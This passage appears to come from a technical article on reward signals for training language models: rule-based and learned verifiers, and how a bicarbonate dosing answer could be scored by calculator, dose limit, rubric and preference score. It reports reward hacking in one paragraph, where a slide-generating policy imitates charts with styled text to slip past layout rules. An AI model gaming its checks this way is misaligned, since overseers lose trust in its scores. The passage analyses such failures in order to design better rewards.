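| *GLM-5*, February | Anything that a fixed rule can express | The rest of general training, with both single scores and written evaluations |
| *Step 3.5 Flash*, February | Logic, code, following instructions | Science and mathematics answers, open-ended tasks, research reports |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, June | Predictions with an executable check | All predictions, by rubric |
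| *AgentOmnia*, July | Formats and answers with a reference | Decisions that don't match a single reference |

In science and mathematics, the Step team found that a model-based verifier gave results 2.0% better on average than a rule-based one, perhaps because rules reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms. OpenAI's work on ARGO also examined chat reward models fitted to preferences. Neither that work nor these reports compare a learned score with the alternatives on the same open-ended task, so the developers' choices show what they find practical rather than what produces the most accurate answers.

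Rules also need revision when they are only part of the reward. *CogEvol* (2026), which generates teaching slides and interactive pages, bases 60% of the slide reward on a model that looks at the slide and 40% on layout rules. The rules went through five versions as the policy found ways around them. At one point, the policy imitated charts with styled text to avoid the rules for real charts.

### Splitting up a dosing answer

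For the bicarbonate question, a developer could give each part of the answer to the scorer best suited to it.

| Part of the answer | Scorer | Error it catches | Error that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | Calculator | A slip such as 708 | A wrong formula or a wrong input |
| Dose and rate | Reference database with a limit for the first four hours | 780 mEq at once | A dose within the limit that is wrong for this patient |
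| Reasons, warnings and follow-up | Rubric written by physicians | No explanation of the partial correction | A danger that no criterion mentions |
| Clarity and order | Preference score | The dose buried in the last paragraph | A confident tone that hides any of these errors |

Which answer wins depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose the rubric has a weight of 0.9 and the dose limit 0.1. With a lenient judge, the dangerous answer gets 0.61 and the safe one 0.54. With a strict judge, the dangerous answer gets 0.49 and loses. If the dose limit is a veto, the safe answer wins with either judge, provided that the program reads the recommended dose correctly. The program could misread an answer that mentions both 150 and 780, so the policy should state its final dose in a fixed field.

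Some errors would pass all four scorers. Bicarbonate moves potassium from the blood into cells, which is dangerous if the patient's potassium is already low. None of the rubric's seven criteria covers potassium, and the question doesn't include the patient's level. A physician could add a criterion that rewards asking for the level, but the same problem arises with every other fact the rubric's author forgot.

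The question also seems to contain an error. By the standard formula, the patient's pH of 7.05 and bicarbonate of 5 imply a base deficit of about 23, not 40, which would reduce the full correction from 780 mEq to about 450. The rubric requires 780, and checking only the multiplication with a calculator would not reveal the error. An answer that corrected the base deficit to 23 would lose points. A second calculation before training, to check the patient's values against one another, would have caught the problem.
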